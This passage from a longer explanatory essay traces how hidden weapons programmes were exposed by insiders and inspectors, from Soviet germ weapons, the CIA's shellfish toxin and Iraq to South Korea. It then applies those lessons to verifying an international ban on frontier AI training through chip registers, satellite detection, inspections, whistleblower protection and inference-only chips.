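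The deception's effect is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they falsely believed the United States was making one. But Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, told Congress that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since leaders who had already decided to cheat might still have produced more anthrax because of what they heard. Leitenberg also notes that the Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but the papers he had date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what anyone believed in 1971.

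Alibek said he sincerely believed in a hidden American programme until December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States and saw that they had long been out of use. Soviet intelligence had never found such a programme. The belief was convenient for people whose careers depended on germ weapons, and there were no inspectors to correct it. The American and Soviet governments had deleted inspections from the British draft, and in doing so the Americans gave up a way to prove that they had stopped.

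### Eleven grams in a CIA storeroom

The United States had stopped making germ weapons, but the CIA still had some poison in a storeroom. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated this in September 1975, and its *Intelligence Activities* (1976) contains the hearings.

Since 1952 the CIA had paid the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, to work on poisons and ways of delivering them. One of the poisons was shellfish toxin, which attacks the nervous system and has no specific antidote. The spy-plane pilot Gary Powers carried some over the Soviet Union in 1960, on a drill hidden in a silver dollar, in case he wanted to kill himself. On 14 February 1970 Nixon extended his ban on germ weapons to toxins and ordered all stocks destroyed except those needed for defensive research.

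Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of the CIA's side, told Fort Detrick to end the project and dispose of the stock as it saw fit. The Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon* gives his account of what happened next. Before the Army listed the CIA's five grams of shellfish toxin for destruction, an official at the laboratory telephoned to ask whether the agency wanted to keep them. Gordon discussed the offer with his project officer and a consultant, and they accepted. The toxin had taken years of expensive research to develop, and they decided that it was a chemical and so not covered by the ban on biological weapons. They put it in a freezer in Washington and told none of their superiors.

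The distinction was a poor excuse, because the February order was specifically about toxins. Gordon replied that the White House announcement called toxins chemical substances rather than living organisms. He also learned in 1975 that the containers held about 11 grams, because Fort Detrick had sent some of the Army's toxin along with the CIA's. Another witness told the Church Committee that the Pentagon had ordered Fort Detrick's laboratories in January 1970 to make a complete inventory. The Pentagon later extended the inventory to toxins, but the Army's extra grams still escaped destruction.

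William Colby, who became the CIA's director in 1973, had repeatedly told his staff to report past activities that might now look questionable. In late April 1975 an officer who had not worked directly on the project told him about the link with Fort Detrick. Investigators went through the few surviving files and searched a vault about eight feet by ten. On 20 May they found the toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom. The agency told the White House and then Congress. A CIA official estimated that the toxin could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it. The CIA also had an electric pistol that silently fired poisoned darts.

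Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about the work at Fort Detrick. Richard Helms, the director in 1970, and his deputy for covert operations remembered giving clear instructions to destroy the stock. Gordon swore that he never received them. They may all have been telling the truth, since so few people knew about the project that hardly anyone could check. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reports that Helms called the episode "an aberration". It adds that CIA officials had considered other poisons in the storeroom exempt because nobody intended them as general weapons of war.

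Church said the CIA had also held the toxin for five years in defiance of an international commitment. That was an overstatement, because the Biological Weapons Convention took effect only in March 1975 and gave members nine months to destroy their stocks. Gordon had instead broken the president's order. He does not seem to have wanted to poison anyone, and mainly disliked the idea of destroying something so hard to make. If his superiors were telling the truth, the case shows that a head of state can order a stock destroyed, declare in good faith that it is gone, and be wrong.

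### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel it declared. But from the early 1980s it was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton University workshop, notes that the inspectors' normal checks did not cover most of this work.

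Iraq kept its programme secret until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then gave inspectors much wider powers, and an Iraqi engineer who had defected told the Americans what to look for. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying huge magnets for separating uranium out of a military base, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to keep the inspectors away.

Iraq hid its germ weapons for four more years while inspectors were in the country. The inspectors noticed that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to cultivate bacteria, although its hospitals needed only a small fraction of that. When they kept asking about it, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had grown germs for weapons, but claimed that it had never loaded any into bombs. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes,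 fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials assumed that he would reveal everything, so they took the inspectors to a large store of documents at a chicken farm and admitted that they had loaded germs into bombs and missile warheads.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons in 1991, which turned out to be largely true. But Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone.

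By 2002 the American and British governments were claiming that Iraq still had such weapons and was making more. One important source was another Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence about germ laboratories mounted on trucks. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, used his story at the Security Council in February 2003. Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November and had found no such laboratories. On 7 March the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. They searched the country and found no stockpiles, and Curveball eventually admitted he had made the story up.

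In 2003 governments with their own intelligence services, not the inspectors, raised the false alarm. They preferred a defector's story to inspection results that were only a few days old.

### South Korea's experiments

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA about laboratory work it should have reported years earlier. Its scientists had extracted less than a gram of plutonium in 1982, and in 2000 they had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to around 90 per cent, and need kilograms of it. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

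South Korea had just accepted stricter rules that required it to declare more of its research and allow inspectors into more places. The inspectors had also been asking about traces of plutonium they found in samples taken in 1997. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. The experiments were far too small to produce a weapon, and the government had reported them itself, so leniency was reasonable. But Iran, which was under much heavier pressure over its own undeclared nuclear work, could complain that an American ally had been treated leniently.

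### When the violations came to light

| Forbidden activity | Began | Exposed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Expanded from 1971, in violation from 1975 | 1989, admitted in 1992 | Defectors, ten years after an accident raised suspicion |
| CIA shellfish toxin | 1970 | 1975 | An employee's tip, then an internal search |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | A defector and inspectors, after a lost war |
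| Iraqi germ weapons | Mid-1980s | 1995 | Inspectors with import records, then a defection |
| South Korean plutonium | 1982 | 2004 | The government's own report, after inspectors took samples |
| South Korean enriched uranium | 2000 | 2004 | The government's own report, under stricter rules |

These activities stayed hidden for four to 22 years, and insiders helped expose four of the six. They told inspectors and foreign governments things that no satellite could have shown, such as the purpose of a fermenter or what was inside a locked vault. In Iraq, insiders and inspectors were most effective together, because the inspectors used import records to ask awkward questions and, once Kamel defected, it was pointless for Iraq to keep lying.

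Inspectors can sometimes detect cheating without an insider. In 1992 IAEA chemists analysed samples from a North Korean plant and found that it had separated plutonium more often than the government had admitted.

The table can't show how often cheats get caught, because nobody knows how many forbidden programmes there have been in total. A country whose secret programme has never been exposed is missing from the table, and it may look exactly like one that complied.

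The missing programmes probably also differ from the ones in the table. They may be smaller, with fewer people who could talk, and they may belong to countries that have stayed strong. Iraq opened up after a military defeat, and Yeltsin confessed after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A great power that suffers neither can keep its laboratories closed, as Russia has with its military ones, so the table may well exaggerate such a power's risk of being caught.

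### Asking the public to inspect

Since insiders have exposed so much, those enforcing a ban could try to recruit them. This approach, called societal verification, relies on citizens, scientists and employees to report violations by their own government or employer. Leo Szilard, who had failed to keep fission research out of the journals in 1939, suggested a role for civil society in inspections in 1946. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) developed the idea in much more detail under the name "inspection by the people".

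Melman, who taught at Columbia University, treated disarmament as a question of manpower. He estimated that building a long-range missile took about 400,000 hours of work. A country would need 200 to 400 of these missiles to devastate a large enemy, so it would have to find 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour in secret. He thought that with so many people involved, a single defector could reveal the whole effort.

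He wanted the treaty to require every citizen to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would advertise on radio and television, explain what to look for, and protect people who came forward, if necessary by moving them abroad. To check that governments were not intercepting reports, inspectors would post test letters to themselves from all over a country and see whether they arrived untouched.

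Pollsters asked people in six countries whether they would report secret weapons work to such an inspectorate. In Japan 83 per cent said yes, in the United States 80 per cent, and in Britain 50 per cent. People risk nothing by saying yes to a pollster, and Melman didn't expect all of them to follow through, but he argued that even half of them would be a massive source of support.

Melman also asked three teams of technically trained people to find ways to beat his system. They thought that making complicated weapons in secret would be very hard. The team that did best proposed hiding finished weapons while disarmament was getting under way, and Melman agreed that this was the method most likely to work. Hiding finished weapons takes few people, and the CIA's toxin was a later, small-scale example.

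RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described a similar approach, in which inspectors look for violations "in people, not in places". Szilard proposed in 1961 that the accused government should pay an informer a million dollars, tax-free, and get the money back if the information proved false.

Joseph Rotblat returned to the idea after the Cold War in *Societal Verification* (1993). He argued that technical inspections that work 90 to 95 per cent of the time are good enough for most weapons. But in a world without nuclear weapons, a government that had hidden a few could blackmail everyone else, so he wanted a second method to catch what the inspectors missed.

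Rotblat proposed that a disarmament treaty should require every member to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international body, so that reporting one's own government would no longer be treason. He also wanted scientists to keep a register of their colleagues' jobs and publications, because an expert who suddenly stops publishing may have started secret work. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the two countries were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

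### What reporting depends on

*Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971) sets out four conditions for a system that relies on people to report violations. Enough people must be willing to report, they must have a safe way to do so, they must be able to recognise a violation, and somebody must be able to tell true reports from false ones.

The CIA case met all four conditions once the director had asked for reports and in effect promised to listen. The Soviet programme failed at least the first two, and Biopreparat's cover made the third difficult for many of its staff. Soviet institutions told people only what they needed to know for their work, so a technician who tended fermenters might not know what they were for. Melman thought inspectors could monitor preparations for germ warfare because the work needed specialised staff and equipment. He did not foresee that a real vaccine industry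 would employ the same specialists.

Portnoy also saw that people might not notice a small violation. Building hundreds of missiles would involve thousands of workers, but a handful of scientists and politicians might put together three or four suitcase-sized nuclear bombs.

He also worried that a government could flood the inspectorate with false reports to hide its own violations. He took some comfort from the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and dismissed about 95 per cent without asking the accused government to comment. For arms control, he suggested letting a rival power check each report against its own satellites and spies. This might catch many hoaxes, but the Iraq war showed how badly such a check can fail when the rival wants to believe the report.

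Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports and investigated the people who sent signed ones. This rule would reduce hoaxes, but in a dictatorship the informers who know the most often have the greatest need to stay anonymous.

### Punishment and closed societies

Even a democracy can punish people for revealing its violations. Germany, then a democracy, secretly rearmed in the 1920s in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. In 1929 the editor Carl von Ossietzky published an accurate article about its hidden air force, and in 1931 a court sentenced him to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets.

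Rotblat cites Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs and details of Israel's nuclear weapons work in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent eighteen years in prison. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not exposed a violation, and Israel kept its weapons. Rotblat's proposed whistleblower law might protect someone like Vanunu if his government passed and respected it, but a government secretly breaking a treaty may not respect that law either.

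Melman warned in 1958 that his method might be of little use in the Soviet Union, where people could not safely criticise the government. The later history of the germ programme supports him. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people knew enough to expose it. Even if each had only a 1 in 14,000 chance of speaking out, there would have been about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them would. The programme had violated the convention for more than fourteen years before Pasechnik defected, so fear and secrecy must have worked extremely well.

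Rotblat hoped international pressure would reduce the problem. A dictator like Saddam Hussein would have to either refuse the treaty and face sanctions, or join it and accept monitoring offices to which citizens could report. But inspectors were in Iraq for most of the 1990s, and its scientists still had good reason to fear talking to them. Kamel returned to Baghdad in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and was killed within days.

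Governments have not been keen on the idea. The Princeton workshop report says that a "Rotblat clause" came up during the talks on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but that the negotiators did not agree to it. No nuclear-armed state took part in those talks, so even countries with no nuclear weapons to hide were reluctant.

Even without a treaty, outsiders can now do some of what Rotblat wanted. Bansak (2012) imagined populations monitoring a nuclear test ban by using their phones as earthquake detectors. Private researchers buy satellite pictures and publish what they find at suspected nuclear sites. They risk much less than an employee does, but they can see only what is visible from outside. Satellite pictures would not have revealed the CIA's freezer, for example. The workshop report describes these researchers as having a "selective gaze". Most are in the United States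 and Western Europe and tend to study the countries that worry their own governments, so the United States and its allies get less scrutiny than their rivals.

An insider who fears punishment at home also needs somewhere to go. Pasechnik could approach the British because they wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was cheating. If the great powers jointly enforced a ban and jointly broke it, none of them would want to hear from someone like him. A smaller country could take him in only if it was willing to anger all of them.

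## Detecting hidden AI development by a state

Soviet germ-weapons factories were hard to recognise because a fermenter for vaccines looks much like a fermenter for weapons. A government secretly training a leading AI system would leave more evidence, because it would need many thousands of specialised chips running together for months, with electricity to power them and machinery to cool them. Most proposals for policing AI therefore start with the chips.

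### Why the proposals track hardware

AI systems improve through better algorithms, better data and more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run them. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Compute requires buildings, power lines and cooling plants, so outsiders are much more likely to see it than an algorithm that fits on a disk.

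The chips also come from very few companies. According to Scher and colleagues' draft agreement against superintelligence, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the chips' high-bandwidth memory. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) The panel that planned the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 wanted control of the world's uranium for much the same reason.

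Restricting the supply of chips does little to stop the governments that control that supply. The two countries best placed to build superintelligence in secret, the United States and China, are also the hardest to cut off. The US government can keep Nvidia's best chips from a rival, but no foreign government can stop the Pentagon from buying them. China has its own chip industry, though it is less advanced.

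### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would apply these limits, which they describe as best guesses:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
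| Small-scale training | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning a group of connected or co-located chips | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only at a declared, monitored site |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would cross a 16-chip threshold by accident.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much compute, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. They chose this limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a numerical ban, whose limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

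The draft also avoids the disputes over purpose that weaken the Biological Weapons Convention. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say the model is for, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions. The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. This is stricter than the convention's exemption for biodefence, because a government could not authorise its own runs.

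### What a forbidden training run would need

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. This is about 40 per cent of the H100's rated maximum at 16-bit precision, which allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so reaching the limit in that time takes

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290 chips.

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, the group draws about 0.4 megawatts. An H100 uses 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest is an assumed allowance for servers, networking and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would lower the total to 0.3 megawatts.

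A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025 by outside estimates, needs 500 times as many chips and as much power, or about 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts. That is the consumption of nearly 300,000 homes, based on Scher and colleagues' comparison of one H100 with an average American home.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. A developer with twice as much time needs half as many. Assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time, Scher and colleagues calculate that 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. Newer chips do more work per watt. But the example covers only one successful run, and developers usually also need computing power for experiments and failed attempts.

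A project can break the draft's limit with no more electricity than an ordinary commercial customer uses, while a project on the scale of the largest companies needs as much as a city. To break the limit, a private group would still have to get 290 expensive chips past sellers and export officials. That is a small purchase for a government, whose own officials handle the paperwork.

Foreign satellites could easily detect a 200-megawatt site, but their images would not show what it was computing. The draft therefore makes it a violation to leave such a site undeclared, whatever it is used for.

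### Registering the chips and watching them

Each member would have to give the technical body a register of its chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list their location, type, quantity, connections and, where possible, serial numbers. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

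Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin on the first day for every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. It would take up to two years to reach the smallest clusters.

National authorities would find most of these chips through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians. These methods would work poorly for other countries trying to find chips that a government itself is hiding. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They want foreign inspectors to check samples of the manufacturers' sales data, but Nvidia is subject to American law and Huawei to Chinese law, so each government has legal power over some of the companies whose records could expose it.

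The starting stock is uncertain too. According to Scher and colleagues, smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A single organisation with 1 million H100s could do almost seven runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at once, though there is no particular reason to think that one organisation has them all.

New chips are easier to track. Monitors would follow each one from the factory to its installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The factory is a better place to check than the border, where a cheating government controls the customs officers. Checking there works best when the factory is in another country.

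At declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run an existing one, for example to answer a question. Connecting chips with slow cables can therefore prevent them from training a model while still letting them run one. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

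Chips that report on themselves remotely would need fewer inspection visits, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to resist a competent government.

The draft lets more sensitive sites rely on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues have military and intelligence data centres in mind, and worry that this could look unfair. The bigger worry is that a government would probably choose these sites for a secret programme. It could cite military secrecy, as the United States did for its biodefence laboratories. If the automated checks are inconclusive, the rule about switching chips off still applies, but few governments would want to turn off their intelligence services' computers to satisfy a rival.

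### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the policing of AI hardware into keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. They argue that as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to become intractable.

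This is because the other tasks have a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a declared data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production at the handful of factories that make them. But governments cannot shut down a hidden data centre until they find it.

The table combines their findings with the assumptions of the worked example. It describes sites that nobody has tried to hide.

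| H100-equivalents | Power at 1.4 kW each | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 290 days | Nothing distinctive from outside |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | Large cooling plant that satellites can usually pick out |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | Hard to miss |

The break at 10,000 chips comes mainly from one analysis of satellite images. Its software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is thin and that intelligence agencies may do better.

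Sales records can also help detect hidden AI development. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The buildings it identified hold only about 15 per cent of the total, but it was looking only for very large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could find the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, so the largest hidden cluster is likely to have far fewer than a million chips.

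Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A government is better able to hide a site than anyone else. Satellites don't need its permission, but it can deny surveillance aircraft access to its airspace and refuse to let its power companies help search electricity records for suspicious customers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other, so their estimates are probably optimistic when the suspect is a great power.

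The smallest number of chips that satellites can reliably find is more than 600 times the draft's limit of 16. The limit may still be useful as a domestic law, because police can enforce it against companies and hobbyists, but rival governments would find it nearly impossible to check each other's compliance from outside.

Not every hidden site would be dangerous. In 100 days, 10,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, or roughly a fourteenth of the 5 × 10^26 in the example. A secret programme of that size would fall well short of the largest companies. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the gap will close in around two and a half years. Outsiders can therefore rely on finding large sites only while the ban also slows the research that reduces the compute needed.

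### Two rival inspectorates

Under the draft, the United States and China would each verify compliance using their own satellites, intercepted communications and agents. Members could not interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them, a rule the draft borrows from Cold War missile treaties.

Spying between rival states is the draft's best answer to the problem of a government that inspects itself. An American intelligence agency has a strong incentive to find a secret Chinese data centre, and no official in Beijing can order it to stop looking. Other countries benefit less because they would depend on what the two rivals chose to tell them, and they have reason to be wary after the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

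Inspectors would eventually have to enter suspected sites. If neither Council member, the United States or China, blocked a challenge inspection, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The host and the country requesting the inspection would both have to accept the members of the team. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless both Council members agreed to change the limit.

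Twenty would be plenty for checking giant data centres but very few for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, not counting other buildings with similar loads. The inspectors would need to know in advance roughly where to go. They might also arrive too late. Traces of plutonium can stay in a laboratory for years, as they did in South Korea, but a finished training run may leave no comparable evidence.

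### Restricting research and questioning researchers

Limits on hardware stay effective longer if algorithms stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. A secret improvement of that size would reduce the number of chips needed in the example from 145,000 to about 20,000.

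The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. It does not restrict research for specific uses such as medicine or climate modelling. The technical body would keep a list of approved methods, and anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code and data beforehand. If the code contained an important method that was not on the list, somebody had probably done forbidden research.

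In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures governments could use to check that such a ban works, from reviewing computer code to sting operations. He warns that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they could be used to test new ideas and run AI systems that do the research themselves, and reviewing the code at declared sites would not reveal either activity.

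Research also needs far less hardware than a full training run. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had made about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But developers need larger experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale, and a hidden programme would be easier to detect at that stage.

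People may be easier to track than such small clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Officials could interview these researchers, notice when they change jobs, and place American and Chinese auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. Joseph Rotblat's register of scientists would have worked similarly.

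Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. The estimate also fits private research much better than a state programme, where staff may believe their work is legal because their government ordered it.

Interviews with researchers have the same problem. Both the draft and Scher's later paper would let the researcher's home government oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. But if that government is the suspect, its representative may be listening while the researcher decides whether to expose it. Iraqi scientists faced a similar situation. A private interview abroad would be safer, though an oppressive government could still threaten relatives at home.

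Scher also suggests international search warrants, perhaps issued by a judge appointed with the host country's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" that the suspected state cannot refuse, though no member has ever done so.

### Whistleblowers and orders from above

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find a covert project. He recommends secure reporting channels, including anonymous ones, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He adds that paying whistleblowers might help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

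The draft agreement would make much of this binding. Members could not punish anyone for reporting a violation in good faith, and non-disclosure agreements could not prevent such reports. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement.

These protections would be powerful for a company's employee. But someone in a secret state laboratory faces secrecy laws and a security service, and the government that promised not to retaliate has the most to lose. Provisions that don't depend on that government's goodwill are therefore more valuable, such as a channel it cannot read and another country willing to take the employee in. Pasechnik had to arrange his own escape from the Soviet Union, but the draft would require other members to grant asylum to someone like him.

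Scher also suggests that leaders publicly declare that taking part in forbidden research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it, and that officials repeat this at every level of command. He cites as a precedent a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal powers.

After such a declaration, a scientist whom a general recruits for a secret project could no longer assume that the head of state would approve, and could quote the declaration when refusing. This might well have helped in a case like the CIA's shellfish toxin, where middle-ranking officials defied the president. It would do less if the president were behind the programme, because he could make the declaration in public and still order the work in secret. He would still be taking a risk, because everyone in the programme would know that he had publicly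 called their work a crime.

The number of people who know about a secret programme may also fall. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, and perhaps eventually all of it. A covert project now needs experts and chips, but it may need only chips once AI can replace the experts. In the earlier example of a hundred employees who might each talk, cutting the staff to ten would lower the chance of a leak from about 63 per cent to just under 10 per cent.

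### How much warning others would get

Detecting a hidden programme is useful only if there is still time to stop it. *AI breakout time*, written shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, bases its approach on the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Similar controls could keep everyone an agreed distance from a forbidden level of AI.

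In Iran, inspectors could count centrifuges, weigh the enriched uranium and calculate how long the country would need to build a bomb. Nobody can do this calculation for superintelligence, because nobody knows how much compute it needs. Negotiators could still choose a lower threshold, such as the ability of the best existing model, and estimate the time needed to pass it.

A government could also break the ban openly by expelling the inspectors and using the data centres it had declared. Scher and colleagues admit that the world might then have little time to react. If countries had dismantled their AI chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the chips are useful for running existing models and because they think monitoring can work.

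The warning time may shrink even if everyone complies at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI while the world's supply of compute keeps growing. The more compute a cheating country has, the sooner it can secretly catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. The agreement holds as long as, for each country, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating does not exceed the benefit of cooperating.

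In one of Gan's examples, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. If both also do safety research and can verify that the other is doing its share, the pause can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the chosen inputs and are not forecasts. To make a pause last longer, monitoring has to become better or cheaper, or the supply of chips that could be used to break the ban has to stop growing.

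### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed in a working paper a pause of about ten years on training new frontier models. During the pause, factories would stop making chips suited to training and make "inference-only" chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus.

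Training requires some operations that inference does not. According to Holliday, an inference-only chip restricts these operations and specialises in those that inference needs. It could run today's models very efficiently, but even a large number of these chips would be of no practical use for training a new model. Manufacturers could also design them to run only approved models.

The rule is attractive for a ban on states because it applies at the factory. Inspectors would not have to monitor how each new chip was used for the rest of its life, and a government that secretly acquired 100,000 of them still could not use them to train a new frontier model. The number of training chips would also stop growing. Since AI chips usually last only a few years, a stockpile hidden at the start would lose much of its value over a ten-year pause.

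Existing chips would still need monitoring, and Fithian accepts that governments would have to register the vast majority of them. He is fairly optimistic about this because businesses already declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities to claim deductions. That is a good reason to expect companies to register their chips honestly, but it hardly applies to a defence ministry, which pays no tax on its computers and answers to the same government as the tax office.

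His argument about scale is stronger. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. It would be hard to divert that much equipment while pretending to use it for something else. But as with the draft agreement, this protection weakens if secret research reduces the number of chips needed.

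Chip factories raise a similar problem to data centres. Fithian thinks a few governments could control the supply of new chips because no country can yet make advanced ones alone. China has come closest but still needs some components from abroad. If it or the United States eventually built a complete supply chain at home, foreign inspectors would have to be inside the factories to know which kind of chip they were making. The plan assumes that both countries want the pause and will keep to it only if each can verify that the other does. Fithian says the tools for verifying this are still in development. IFP, an American policy institute, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare these tools.

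Even a perfect inference-only chip would not stop all progress. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that developers can get frontier-level results from a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP by spending more compute when they run it, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Inference-only chips would be very good at this. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also points out that if somebody has already trained a dangerous system, controls on training become less relevant and governments have to control inference.

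Chips that run only approved models could help with both problems, but somebody would have to approve the models. A government that could secretly add its own military systems to the approved list could run them without hiding its data centres.

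## AI companies that announce limits on themselves

No government had adopted controls like these by December 2026, so the companies with the most chips still decided what to train and when. The heads of several were saying that AI was advancing too fast, and OpenAI and Anthropic had announced limits on their own work. A company that limits itself writes the rule, interprets it and decides when it ends, while competing with others that may not follow it.

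### The 2023 letter and xAI

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the developers did not agree quickly. Elon Musk was among the first to sign.

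Musk had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days earlier. He announced it publicly on 12 July, and the company introduced its first chatbot, Grok, in early November.

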